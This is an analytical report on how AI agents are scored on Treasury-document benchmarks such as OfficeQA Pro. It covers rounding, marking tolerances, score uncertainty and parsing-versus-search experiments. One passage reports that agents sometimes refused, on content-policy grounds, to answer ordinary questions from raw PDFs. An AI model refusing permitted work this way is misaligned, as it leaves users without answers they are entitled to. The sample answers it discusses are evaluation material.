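Rounding too early can make the intercept wrong in the question about income tax receipts. The question requires the slope and intercept to three decimal places, in billions of dollars, with the actual year as the time variable. The mean year is 1935.5, so the intercept is the mean of the receipts minus 1935.5 times the slope. If an agent rounds the slope to three decimals before computing the intercept, the slope may be off by up to 0.0005 and the intercept by up to 0.0005 × 1935.5, or nearly 1, far more than the allowed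 error of 0.0005.

To avoid this in its answer key, *TreasuryQA Bench* adds dollar amounts in exact cents and keeps full precision until it rounds at the end. Databricks similarly instructs agents to use maximum precision, but some still round intermediate results.

An agent can also get the final rounding wrong. In one case from *VADE* (2026), which tests agents on tasks from professional sources, 22,563 divided by 26,044 is 86.634%, but Grok 4.6 wrote 86.64% instead of 86.63%. In another, the task asked for one decimal place and MiniMax-M3 wrote 108% instead of 108.0%. Borderline cases like these, along with some about page references, make up only 2.8% of failed answers in VADE.

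Formula errors are harder to spot because the formula is often valid for some other purpose. The example in *OfficeQA Pro* is variance, which measures how widely values are spread:

population variance = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / n

sample variance = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / (n − 1)

Population variance is for a complete set of values, while sample variance estimates the spread of a larger population from a sample. For the five spending figures in the OLS example, they are 95.76 and 119.70. Sample variance is always 25% higher with five values, and the gap shrinks as the series gets longer. Annual Treasury series are often short, so using the wrong version can change the answer a lot.

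Yang and colleagues give an example from company accounts in which agents used the year-end balance when the formula called for the average of the opening and closing balances. Tank and Nama describe an agent that reported a signed change when the question asked for an absolute one.

Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSkill*, arrived at a similar list using a different method. Their software analyzed an agent's failed attempts at OfficeQA questions and wrote instructions to prevent the same failures. One set targets misread neighboring cells, wrong metrics and wrong time periods. Another makes the agent check for misaligned dates and for confusion between sample and population statistics before calculating.

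However, test builders may not predict agents' mistakes well. TreasuryQA Bench lists 303 plausible wrong answers to its 70 questions, including flipped signs, wrong bases for percentages and misread digits. Across 2,100 attempts, agents gave only 20 of them.

### What a code interpreter prevents

A code interpreter lets the agent write and run a short program. The program can add 24 numbers correctly, keep many digits between steps, and give the same result each time. It also avoids the copying errors that people make. One human solver in Databricks' test typed 0.8525 instead of 0.88525, a kind of mistake that the company never saw from agents. But *OfficeQA Pro* reports that agents occasionally did calculations without the tool and got them wrong.

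Yang and colleagues tested agents that could run Python, and a calculation error was the first error in only 2.7% of failed attempts. Problems with the data came first in 87.7% and a wrong formula in 8.6%. These figures understate calculation errors because they count only the first error in each attempt. A second experiment isolated calculation by giving the agents the formula and the data. Accuracy on company and macroeconomic indicators then generally exceeded 80% and often came close to 100%. Accuracy stayed much lower on the harder questions about technical indicators, which track market prices over moving time windows. Calculation therefore remains a problem when the agent has to arrange many observations in the right order.

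Code carries out the agent's plan even when the plan is wrong. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test in which agents build financial spreadsheets, one agent modeled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46, leaving out the last. Another recorded a payroll tax payment as money coming in. Neither mistake would have stopped the spreadsheet from calculating.

Software libraries also have default settings that an agent may overlook. In Python, the NumPy library calculates the population variance by default, while the pandas library calculates the sample variance. Rounding can also give unexpected results. Python rounds 2.675 to 2.67 because the computer stores the number as a binary fraction slightly below 2.675.

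Code is more useful when the agent also uses it to check that a table's rows add up to its printed totals. One TreasuryQA question asks how much the Census Bureau's net outlays for salaries and expenses changed from fiscal 1979 to fiscal 1980. The printed 1979 subtotal is $50,521,194.74, but the rows above it add up to $50,531,194.75, and a separate calculation from the appropriation gives the same result. The correct change is 9.11%. Eight of 30 attempts used the printed subtotal and answered 9.13%.

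Agents do not always act on the result of such a check. Seven of the 70 questions in TreasuryQA Bench involve a printed figure that doesn't match its table's totals. Agents answered these correctly in 24% of attempts, compared with 41% for the rest. In 30 failed replies, the agent reported the printed figure even though its check had pointed to the right answer.

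## How answers are marked and how certain the scores are

Databricks marks OfficeQA answers with a program, so scoring needs neither a human expert nor an AI judge. Each answer gets 1 or 0, and the score is the percentage of ones.

### The error formula

For a reference answer y and an agent's answer ŷ, the program calculates

absolute relative error = |(ŷ − y) / y| × 100%

An answer passes if its relative error is no larger than the tolerance. In an example from *OfficeQA Pro*, the reference answer is 543 million and the agent answers 543.1 million. The error is 0.018%, so the answer fails at 0% tolerance and passes at 0.1%. Databricks uses 0% for its main results on both Pro and Pro V2.

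A percentage tolerance allows larger absolute errors on larger numbers. At 0.1%, an agent can be off by up to 19,519 and still pass if the reference answer is 19,519,306. If the reference answer is 142, no other whole number passes.

The formula heavily penalizes small errors when the answer is a small difference between large amounts. In the question about the State Department's appropriations, a $90,000 error was about 1% of one sum but put the final answer off by 335%.

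If the reference answer is zero, the formula divides by zero. At 0% tolerance, a program can avoid this by checking whether the two numbers are equal, but at any other tolerance it needs a separate rule. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from their past attempts, gives a rule for a spreadsheet test that allows a difference of up to 0.01 if either value is zero. The strictness of this rule depends on the unit, since 0.01 is one cent when answers are in dollars but $10 million when they are in billions of dollars.

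### Where a marking program can go wrong

A marking program first has to find the number in the agent's reply. An example program in *Custom Scorers*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing toolkit, takes the last number, so it would read "2,602 million dollars in 1940" as 1940. The program in *Scientific Agents* (2026) takes the first number, so it would make the same mistake with "In 1940, 2,602 million dollars". Databricks and Guo et al. reduce this risk by having agents put the final answer between special tags.

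Units are harder to handle. The reference answer for defense spending in 1940 is "2,602", without a unit. A program that ignores units would accept the wrong answer "2,602 billion". A program that turns "million" into six zeros would reject the correct answer "2,602 million" unless it also treats the reference answer as being in millions.

An agent may also lose credit for extra words. *SkillSpec* (2026) describes software that rewrites an agent's instructions after failures. After one rewrite, GPT-5.4's instructions were to leave words or signs such as "inflow" or "%" out of OfficeQA answers unless the question required them. Accuracy on the validation questions rose from 65.3% to 72.2%. Those percentages would match a gain of five questions out of 72, so part of the rise could be chance.

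For dates and answers with several parts, *OfficeQA Pro* requires "overlap in both the primary text and numerical components". This stops an answer from passing when only the month or only the number is right. But if a program only checks that every reference number appears somewhere in the answer, an answer that swaps the slope and the intercept still passes. A program that treats years as ordinary numbers can also accept the wrong year when the tolerance is above zero. The years 1977 and 1978 differ by only 0.05%, and at 1% tolerance an answer could be 19 years off.

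Text answers matter less, because nearly all Pro answers are numerical. EvalScope's marking program, adapted from the official one, passes a text answer if it contains the reference text, regardless of capitals, so "not March" and "March or April" would both match "March". *Scientific Agents* tested its own program on negated and hedged answers like these. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing marking programs, warns that open-ended synonym replacement can also make different answers count as the same.

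An audit of a different test suggests that marking fails right answers more often than it passes wrong ones. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that its marking program mostly erred by rejecting correct answers whose wording was not in its answer key. On one question, 12 of 36 attempts passed, all from three of the six AI companies, whose models happened to mention something the question had not asked for. Human reviewers found no mistakes among 25 answers that the program had passed, though a sample this small cannot rule out an error rate of up to about 13%.

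MADQA's builders gave up on comparing strings for this reason. According to *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, 35% of the answers that their first, string-based measure scored at zero were actually correct. They switched to a language model as judge and measured how often it recognizes right answers (sensitivity) and wrong ones (specificity). The standard correction for such a judge is

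corrected accuracy = (observed accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For example, if the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, an observed accuracy of 80% becomes 82.4% after correction. Scores also depend on which model is the judge. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a test on long PDFs, therefore asks researchers to name the judge model and its provider with every score.

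### How much error to allow

Databricks defends 0% tolerance with the examples of an invoice number that is off by one and a revenue forecast that is off by 5%. The invoice example is convincing, but invoice numbers are labels, like the warrant numbers in the question about John Jay, and a percentage error is meaningless for labels. The forecast example shows that a 5% tolerance is too lenient for some business decisions, but it doesn't show that a 0.1% tolerance is.

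A better argument for exact match is that a small error can come from a serious mistake. The table below lists wrong answers from OfficeQA and similar questions, and the smallest of the usual tolerances (0.1%, 1% and 5%) at which each would pass.

| Mistake | Error | Passes at |
|---|---|---|
| Debt figures from the June 2010 bulletin, revised in September | 0.01%, according to Databricks | 0.1% |
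| Printed subtotal that does not match its rows (9.13% for 9.11%) | 0.2% | 1% |
| Debt ratio recalled from memory, with the wrong definition of debt | About 0.5% | 1% |
| Forecast from a series with one misread digit | 1.9% | 5% |
| Fiscal-year values in a calendar-year regression | 31.6% | None |
| Wrong pair of public works figures (542 for 142) | 282% | None |

The last case comes from Tank and Nama, whose agent had the right answer until an added set of instructions led it to different figures. A 5% tolerance marks this answer wrong but accepts the misread digit, which in the earlier example made rising spending look as if it was falling.

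Scores rise as the tolerance widens. They rise steeply for models without any documents, because these models have memorized the rough size of many figures. Databricks describes the rise as gradual for its first agents, which could search the archive. It attributes the near misses to small differences in source values that carry through the calculation.

The case against exact match is that two careful analysts can get slightly different answers by rounding at different steps, using different editions of a price index, or taking a figure from different bulletins. Databricks acknowledges that a figure may have several legitimate values, depending on the publication date. Its rule about using the latest revision settles many of these cases, if the reference answers follow it.

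Parsewise reports that later bulletins supersede the official answers to 15 of the 133 Pro questions. Its system scores 58.65% (78 correct) with the official answers and 69.92% (93 correct) with the revised ones, so all 15 changes turned a failure into a success. This would be expected if the company looked for revisions mainly where its own system had failed. A fair correction would also require checking for outdated official answers that Parsewise had matched, and rescoring the other systems.

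*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* acknowledges a similar bias. Its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently but scored zero on. This method finds faulty reference answers efficiently, but it doesn't estimate the error rate in the whole test. The reviewers left about 95 other disputed answers unchanged because they could not prove them wrong.

A tolerance of 0.1% would settle some disputes over small revisions, but it would also give credit to agents that never checked for revisions. When the reference answer is out of date, it is better to correct it.

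OfficeQA accuracy scores can follow different marking rules. The usage example in the OfficeQA repository's README sets a 1% tolerance, and EvalScope defaults to 1%, so scores from either are not comparable with Databricks' published results.

Some researchers also give partial credit while improving an agent, which shows whether its wrong answers are getting closer to correct. *SkillSmith* (2026) checks each answer at five tolerances from 0% to 10% and awards a fifth of a point for each one it passes. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* also uses five tolerances but gives each tolerance t the weight 1 / (1 + 20t), so stricter checks count for more. An answer that is 0.01% off would score 0 with Databricks, 0.7 under the weighted rule, 0.8 in *SkillSmith* and 1 in EvalScope. For its published accuracy figures, *SkillSmith* uses only the 0% tolerance unless it specifies otherwise.

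### Right answers from the wrong evidence

An agent can reach the reference answer without finding the evidence. Six leading models answered an average of 11.2% of MADQA's questions correctly without seeing the documents. Its builders attribute about 3 percentage points of this to luck on questions with two possible answers, and the rest to memory.

MADQA therefore also scores the pages that an agent cites. With precision as the share of cited pages that are in the reference list, and recall as the share of the reference list that the agent cites,

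Page F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a question needs two pages and the agent cites both plus an irrelevant one, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and the F1 score is 0.8. Doc F1 applies the same calculation to whole documents.

The two scores together can show where a system fails to locate its evidence. A Claude agent with a semantic search tool answered 72.6% of questions correctly, with a Doc F1 of 89.5 but a Page F1 of only 51.1. It usually found the right document but often cited the wrong pages. MADQA scores answers and citations separately, so a correct answer gets full credit even if its citations are poor.

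Scoring by evidence would be harder with the Treasury Bulletins because the same figure may appear in several issues. An agent that used a valid source missing from the reference list would lose points. OfficeQA's data files name the source bulletins for each question, so researchers could calculate a rough document score. Scoring by page would also miss cases where an agent reads the wrong column on the right page.

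Answer-only marking also gives the same zero to an agent that rounds incorrectly at the last step and an agent that never opens the archive. A rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, can give them different scores. GDP.pdf marks its free-text answers with rubrics, but a person or model has to judge whether an answer meets each criterion.

*DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a test of research agents on the web, gives partial credit. By default, a monetary answer within 10% of the reference gets full marks, and one further off gets half if its sign and direction are right. When the reference answer is a range, the agent also has to explain how it derived its own range to get full marks. These rules suit estimates, for which no exact figure exists. But on a Treasury question, the 10% rule would give half marks to the regression that was off by 31.6%.

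### The margin of error on one score

Even a perfect marking program leaves uncertainty, because a benchmark has a limited number of questions. With n questions and a share p of correct answers, the usual approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 64 out of 133 on OfficeQA Pro is 48.1%. The standard error is 0.0433, so the 95% confidence interval is 8.5 percentage points either way, or about 40% to 57%. On Pro V2, a score of 54 out of 90 is 60%, with an interval of 10.1 points either way, or about 50% to 70%. Halving the width of an interval requires four times as many questions.

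The interval describes how much the score might have varied if Databricks had drawn a different set of questions of the same kind. It doesn't account for faulty reference answers, and it doesn't apply to other kinds of questions, such as those the difficulty filter removed.

Small leads on a leaderboard are therefore weak evidence that one system is better than another. Parsewise claims the best result with 58.65%, but Claude Fable 5 scored 57.90%, a difference of one question.

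Readers also need to know what a "±" stands for. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* reports Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on 500 questions as 82.2% ± 2.0. The formula above gives a 95% interval of ± 3.4 points, so the published margin is closer to one standard error (1.7 points).

### Comparing two agents on the same questions

Two agents usually answer the same questions, and a comparison can make use of this. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores. If b is the number of questions that only the first agent gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, then

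difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Pairing two agents' results by question narrows the margin of error when the agents tend to find the same questions hard. If one agent scores 64 out of 133 and another scores 52, the difference is 9.0 points. Treating the scores as coming from separate sets of questions gives a 95% margin of 11.9 points, so the lead could easily be chance. But if the first agent alone solved 16 questions and the second alone solved 4, the paired margin is 6.4 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. With the same two scores but a split of 40 to 28, the paired margin is 12.1 points, so pairing gains nothing.

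Pairing helps only a little when comparing the people with Gemini 3 Pro in the MADQA study. Given their split of 54 to 53, the margin is 4.1 points with pairing and 4.7 without. Pairs of models with similar accuracy agreed with each other considerably more, so pairing should help more when comparing them.

Paired results also show changes that are hard to see in totals, where gains and losses largely cancel out. Tank and Nama gave agents different libraries of written instructions and compared the outcomes question by question. Depending on the model and its software, the choice of library made a difference on 36, 40 or 13 questions. Some of these outcomes might have changed anyway if the agents had simply tried again.

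### Running the same agent again

An agent may search for different words on a second attempt and get a different answer. Repeated runs measure this variation, but they don't make up for having few questions. If an agent answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, the variance of its average score over k runs is

variance = (V + W / k) / n

Here V measures how much the probabilities vary from question to question, and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures how unpredictable the agent is on a given question. More runs shrink only the second term.

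If W is 0.08 for the score of 48.1% on 133 questions, V is about 0.17. The margin is then 8.5 points with one run and 7.4 with four, and no number of runs would bring it below about 7.0. Repeated runs are useful for testing whether a new search tool helps on these 133 questions. Adding questions does more than repeating runs to show how an agent would do on other Treasury questions.

Databricks ran three agents four times each and tried a plurality vote, which submits the most common of the four answers and breaks ties at random. Voting raised scores modestly, and more for weaker agents, whose answers probably varied more between runs. The company also calculated what the score would be if a perfect judge picked the best of the four answers. That figure is an upper limit, because a real user doesn't have the reference answer to choose with. A vote takes four runs per question, so its score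 is not directly comparable with a score from a single run.

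## How much failure comes from reading, searching and reasoning

Exact-match marking shows how often an agent fails, but not at which step. To find out, Databricks made one part of the task easier at a time and counted how many more questions its agents answered correctly.

### The two-by-two experiment

For *OfficeQA Pro*, Databricks ran three agents on the 133 Pro questions under four conditions. The agents had either the full corpus or only the oracle pages, as either raw PDFs or text from ai_parse_document. The three agents were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each running in its own company's agent software with the same instructions. With raw PDFs, they also had the preinstalled OCR tools.

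The table gives accuracy at exact match, with the number of correct answers in parentheses. Time, tool calls and cost are averages per question.

| Agent | Documents | Format | Correct | Minutes | Tool calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Full corpus | Raw PDF | 48.1% (64) | 31.2 | 82.4 | $4.55 |
| | Full corpus | Pre-parsed | 54.1% (72) | 5.3 | 68.5 | $5.93 |
| | Oracle pages | Raw PDF | 60.9% (81) | 7.3 | 26.5 | $1.19 |
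| | Oracle pages | Pre-parsed | 66.9% (89) | 3.5 | 24.5 | $2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full corpus | Raw PDF | 36.1% (48) | 13.1 | 57.0 | $1.79 |
| | Full corpus | Pre-parsed | 56.4% (75) | 3.6 | 34.5 | $1.26 |
| | Oracle pages | Raw PDF | 54.9% (73) | 4.4 | 31.6 | $0.44 |
| | Oracle pages | Pre-parsed | 65.4% (87) | 2.2 | 20.7 | $0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Full corpus | Raw PDF | 18.0% (24) | 26.4 | 75.2 | $6.21 |
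| | Full corpus | Pre-parsed | 29.3% (39) | 2.9 | 12.8 | $1.61 |
| | Oracle pages | Raw PDF | 39.1% (52) | 4.2 | 28.4 | $0.76 |
| | Oracle pages | Pre-parsed | 46.6% (62) | 2.6 | 11.4 | $0.23 |

Averaged over the three agents, accuracy was 34.1% with the full corpus of raw PDFs. Parsing the PDFs raised it to 46.6%, and providing the oracle pages raised it to 51.6%. Doing both raised it to 59.6%, which still left about 40% of the questions answered incorrectly.

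Parsing the PDFs in advance saved more time than giving agents the oracle pages. The average time per question fell from 23.6 minutes to 3.9 with pre-parsed text, but only to 5.3 with raw oracle pages, because the agents still had to extract the figures from each page. GPT-5.4 averaged 31.6 tool calls when given only the raw oracle pages, nearly as many as the 34.5 it made when searching the whole archive as text.

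GPT-5.4 and Gemini cost least when given both the oracle pages and pre-parsed text. Claude cost least with raw oracle pages, and pre-parsed text raised its cost from $1.19 to $2.76. Claude also cost more with pre-parsed text on the full corpus, even though it made fewer calls. *OfficeQA Pro* attributes this to reasoning steps that used more tokens.

### Why the gains don't add up

The next table gives the gains in percentage points.

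| Change | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle pages, with raw PDFs | 12.8 | 18.8 | 21.1 | 17.5 |
| Oracle pages, with pre-parsed text | 12.8 | 9.0 | 17.3 | 13.0 |
| Parsing, with the full corpus | 6.0 | 20.3 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Parsing, with oracle pages | 6.0 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Both changes together | 18.8 | 29.3 | 28.6 | 25.6 |

Giving GPT-5.4 the oracle pages raises its score by 18.8 points with raw PDFs but only 9.0 with pre-parsed text. About half of the apparent search problem therefore goes away when the text improves. Poor parsing hurts search as well as reading, because an agent can't find a heading that the OCR has garbled.

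This is also why the contributions can't be added together. GPT-5.4 starts with 48 correct answers. Parsing alone adds 27 and oracle pages alone add 25, for a sum of 52, but the two changes together add only 39.

A simple model makes the overlap clearer. If finding a page and reading it were independent hurdles, each change would multiply the number of correct answers by its own factor. For GPT-5.4 the factors are 75/48 for parsing and 73/48 for oracle pages, so both together should give

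48 × (75/48) × (73/48) ≈ 114 correct answers

The actual number was 87, so for many questions either change seems to have been enough. With good text the agent could find and read the table, and with only a few pages it could work on a bad scan until it had the figure. The same calculation predicts 91 for Claude, which got 89, so the two difficulties look nearly independent in its case. This may be because Claude relied less on OCR programs.

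These comparisons are noisy. Each score is a whole number of questions and probably comes from a single run. If the agents vary between runs as much as in the previous section's example (W = 0.08), that variation alone gives GPT-5.4's shortfall of 13 questions (52 minus 39) a standard error of about 6.5. The overlap is probably real for GPT-5.4, but Gemini's shortfall of five questions could be chance. Databricks also reports averages for the same three agents on 30 questions from OfficeQA Full, where parsing added 6.7 points with the full corpus and 1.1 with oracle pages. The direction is the same, but the sample is tiny and the models are not new.

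### Dividing up the errors

The number of failures each change fixes depends on which change is made first, because failures that either change would fix are counted toward the first. The ranges below cover both orders.

| Questions out of 133 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the full corpus of raw PDFs | 64 | 48 | 24 |
| Gained by parsing | 8 | 14 to 27 | 10 to 15 |
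| Gained by oracle pages | 17 | 12 to 25 | 23 to 28 |
| Still wrong with both | 44 | 46 | 71 |

By this count, parsing accounts for 12% of Claude's failures on the raw archive, 16% to 32% of GPT-5.4's and 9% to 14% of Gemini's. Questions that neither change helped the agent answer correctly are the largest group for every agent, at 54% to 65% of failures. These figures are net, because an agent may also get a question wrong under easier conditions after answering it correctly under harder ones.

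*OfficeQA Pro* reports a higher figure for parsing, a "40–50% failure rate attributable to parsing errors" for agents with raw PDFs. The wording is ambiguous, but it probably means a share of the failures rather than of all questions. Claude failed 52% of the questions, so under the second reading it would have made almost no other kind of error.

The two estimates can both be right. Text from ai_parse_document has errors too, so switching to it removes only some of the parsing failures. An agent that misreads a number may also make a later mistake, in which case it would still get the question wrong with better text. But part of the gain from parsed text may have little to do with legibility, because agents sometimes refused on content-policy grounds to answer questions from raw PDFs and did so much less often with parsed text.

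"Searching" here includes choosing the right version of a figure as well as finding the file. An agent given the oracle pages doesn't have to decide which edition to use, and it no longer sees most of the similar tables it could confuse with the right one. The search gap therefore includes much of what an accountant would call reconciliation.

The split also depends on the parser and the questions. Databricks, which ran the study, sells the parser. When it tried two competing parsers in its own agent, average accuracy was 12 to 19 points lower than with its own, so the same experiment with one of those parsers might have shown little benefit from parsing. On the other hand, the difficulty filter removed questions that agents could answer from the Databricks parser's text but might have failed with raw PDFs, so parsing probably matters more on OfficeQA Full than on Pro.

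### Two misleading percentages

Agents in *OfficeQA Pro* average 34.1% on the full corpus and 46.6% with parsed text. The abstract gives only the first average, followed by a "16.1% average relative performance gain across agents" from parsed documents. A reader would naturally apply that gain to the 34.1% and get 39.6%, which is too low.

A relative gain is the increase divided by the starting score. With the full corpus, the gains are 12.5% for Claude, 56.3% for GPT-5.4 and 62.5% for Gemini, an average of about 44%. With oracle pages, where the agents don't have to search, the gains are 9.9% for Claude and 19.2% for each of the other two. Their average is 16.1%, which matches the abstract's figure.

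Even the 44% relative gain is easy to misread, because relative gains look large when the starting score is low. Gemini's 62.5% gain amounts to 15 more correct answers, while GPT-5.4's smaller percentage gain amounts to 27 more. The average gain of 12.5 percentage points is easier to interpret.

The second figure, "+50.2%", concerns a test without agents, in which a model received the oracle pages and had to answer in a single response. The published scores give relative gains from parsing of 58.3% for Claude, 14.5% for GPT-5.4 and 7.1% for Gemini, an average of about 27%. In a version of the test without web search, the average is about 16%, so neither average is close to 50.2%.

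### Answering in a single call

The single-call test measures how well the models read a page without an agent's tools. The models could search the web, but they had no code interpreter and had to read the PDF directly. The table compares their scores with the agents' scores when both were given the oracle pages.

| Model | Single call, raw PDF | Single call, pre-parsed | Agent, raw PDF | Agent, pre-parsed |
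|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.1% | 57.1% | 60.9% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.1% | 65.4% | 54.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 52.6% | 56.4% | 39.1% | 46.6% |
| Average | 48.6% | 59.6% | 51.6% | 59.6% |

Parsing raised Claude's score by 21 points in a single call but by only six as an agent. With tools, Claude evidently recovered much of what it misread in one pass over the raw pages. Gemini did worse as an agent than in a single call with both raw and parsed pages, so some of the errors in its agent runs must come from the software around the model or the way it used its tools. With parsed oracle pages, the average score was the same with and without an agent.

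*OfficeQA Pro* attributes the weaker raw-PDF scores to nested table layouts and old scans. GPT-5.4 did about 15% worse on questions about documents from the 1930s to the 1970s than on those about later documents, while the gap for Claude and Gemini was about 5%. Old scans probably aren't the main reason for Claude's 21-point gain, since Claude did only slightly worse on the older documents. The comparison is rough, because the later group includes scans up to 1996 and the questions about older tables may be harder for other reasons. The same split for parsed text would show how much of the gap comes from the scans.

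In the single-call tests, web search helped much more when the models had parsed text. Across the three models, it added only one correct answer out of 399 with raw PDFs, but 17 with parsed text. A model that misreads the Treasury figures will get the answer wrong even with the right price index, so fixing one fault helps only once the other is fixed. Parsing and oracle pages had the opposite relationship for GPT-5.4, because fixing either its reading or its searching often made the other fault harmless.

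### The first results, from December 2025

The gains from parsing were quite different in an earlier version of the experiment. In December 2025, Databricks tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 on all 246 questions. It published most of the results as gains in points and in percent, so the scores below are approximate values calculated from those gains.

| System | Raw PDF | Pre-parsed | Gain in points |
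|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, agent with full corpus | 37% | 67% | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.1, agent with full corpus | 44% | 53% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, single call with oracle pages | 53% | 57% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.1, single call with oracle pages | 38% | 70% | 32.4 |

Press reports give slightly different numbers for the agents. VentureBeat gives 67.8% and 52.8% with parsed text, and Härtfelder's *Confronting Reality* gives 37.4% for the Claude agent with raw PDFs.

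By March 2026 the pattern had reversed. When run as agents, the newer Claude model gained 6.0 points from parsing and the newer GPT model gained 20.3. In a single call, the Claude model gained 21.0 points and the GPT model gained 8.3. The gain from parsing can therefore change from one version of a company's models to the next.

Much of the change probably comes from what "raw PDF" meant in each test. In December, the Claude agent had to install its own PDF readers. The two that Databricks names, pdftotext and pdfplumber, extract a PDF's text layer, which Databricks had removed. By March, OCR programs were available from the start. The GPT-5.1 agent already had a parser in December, because OpenAI's file search parsed the PDFs automatically. Its nine-point gain therefore shows the effect of switching parsers, while Claude's 30-point gain is closer to the effect of having a parser at all.

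In the December results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about ten points higher as an agent searching the parsed archive than in a single call with the exact parsed pages. Databricks describes the single-call score as an upper bound for a system with perfect retrieval, but the agent exceeded it. The agent could run code and look up outside values, which helped more than having the right pages. The March experiment is a better guide to how much accuracy is lost to searching because the agents kept their tools in all four conditions.

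### What still fails with the right pages in front of the agent

With parsed oracle pages, Claude still got 44 questions wrong, GPT-5.4 got 46 wrong and Gemini 71. Most of these may be reasoning failures, since the majority are the rounding and formula errors described earlier, but some are failures of other kinds.

Some failures are reading errors that remained after parsing, such as values taken from the wrong row or column. About four questions need a chart, which the parsed text leaves out, so an agent could hardly answer them even with good reasoning.

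Other failures involve values from outside the archive, which the oracle pages don't contain. About 13% of the questions in Databricks' December test needed the web, but the single-call models then had no web search. Databricks listed this among the reasons that even GPT-5.1 missed about 30% of the questions when given parsed pages.

A few of Claude's failures may be correct answers, if Bozhinov is right about the 15 official answers that Parsewise disputes. If Claude was wrongly marked as failing all 15 of those questions, and also failed all four chart questions, 25 other failures would remain, or 19% of the set. This allowance is generous, because Claude may have matched some of the disputed official answers.

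Errors in reasoning and calculation probably caused Claude to miss fewer than a third of the Pro questions, though likely more than any other single cause did. A narrower estimate would require recording the first mistake in each of the 44 failures, as Yang and colleagues did for their financial indicators.

### Newer models

All three models in the experiment date from early 2026, and no later study seems to have repeated all four conditions. In *Databricks partners with OpenAI on GPT-5.5*, Tang, Bilal and colleagues repeat two of the tests with raw PDFs. In a single call with oracle pages and web search, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%, up from 57.1% for GPT-5.4. As an agent with the full corpus, it scored 52.6%, up from 36.1%.

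The second improvement raised the number of correct answers by 46%, from 48 to 70, and reduced errors by 26%, from 85 to 63. But Tang and colleagues call it a "46% reduction in errors", and OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) repeats the figure.

GPT-5.5 answered 22 more questions correctly than the older model on the full task and 10 more with oracle pages. The gap between the two tests shrank from 28 questions to 16, which suggests that GPT-5.5 improved more at finding and extracting figures than at working with them. The gap is only a rough measure, because one test used an agent and the other did not.

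Anthropic's models have also improved on the full task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports OfficeQA Pro scores of 69.0% for that model and 66.9% for Claude Opus 5. Both had to find the tables in documents supplied as extracted text. Opus 5 matched the score that Opus 4.6 had reached when given parsed oracle pages. Without an oracle-page run for Opus 5, it is unclear whether the improvement comes from better searching, better reasoning or both.

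Parsing still seems to matter for these models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 67.1% with extracted text, and contrasts its results with the 57.9% that Databricks measured for Claude Fable 5, which had to read the documents as images. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appear to be the same model with different safeguards, so the nine-point gap is the nearest thing to a repeat of the parsing comparison. It is close to the 12.5-point average in March, but the two companies used different harnesses, and Anthropic warns that scores on this test are "highly sensitive to the evaluation harness". Databricks still sees mid-2026 models make parsing errors, use the wrong periods and confuse categories on the archive behind Pro V2.

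Search also takes up much of the agents' work, whatever its share of the errors. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* tested recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 100 OfficeQA questions. Depending on the model and the arrangement of the files, searches took up 57% to 89% of the agents' turns and 22% to 50% of the cost. Agents needed 3 to 6 search turns per question when all the files were in one folder with descriptive names, and 7 to 16 when the same files had random names and were in folders nested ten deep. The agents kept no memory between sessions, and 42% of their directory listings repeated one that the same model had already requested in another session.

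## What the agent's software adds to the score

Part of an agent's score comes from its harness, the software around the model. To measure how much, Databricks ran each model in two harnesses on the 90 questions of OfficeQA Pro V2 and marked the answers by exact match. One harness came from the model's maker (Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex for OpenAI's). The other was Genie, the agent that Databricks sells for answering questions about company data.

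### Two averages in one announcement

Five models answered an average of 26.0% of the questions correctly in their makers' harnesses. Databricks reports that their average was 24.0 percentage points higher in Genie, or about 50%. The best combination of model and harness reached 60%.

The same announcement also gives an average of 37.5% for the makers' harnesses and 52.8% for Genie, a gain of only 15.3 points. These figures cover Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Databricks does not list the five models behind the 26.0%, but they can't be these four plus one more, because the average would then be 30% even if the fifth model had scored zero.

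The five models are probably the ones Databricks discusses when it compares costs: Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and the Sol, Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. Sonnet 5 scored 15.6% in Claude Code and Sol scored 33.3% in Codex. Fable 5 gained 14.4 points, a relative gain of 32%, so it must have started at about 46% and ended at about 60%, which would make it the best combination. If these are the right five models, Terra and Luna averaged about 18% in Codex.

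Genie seems to help weaker models more. Fable 5 answered 13 more questions correctly in Genie, while the other four models would have gained about 24 each on average.

One passage in the announcement mixes the two comparisons. It gives 37.5% as the score of the makers' harnesses and 24.0 points as Genie's gain. These add up to 61.5%, which is higher than any Genie configuration scored.

### How much of the gain is parsing?

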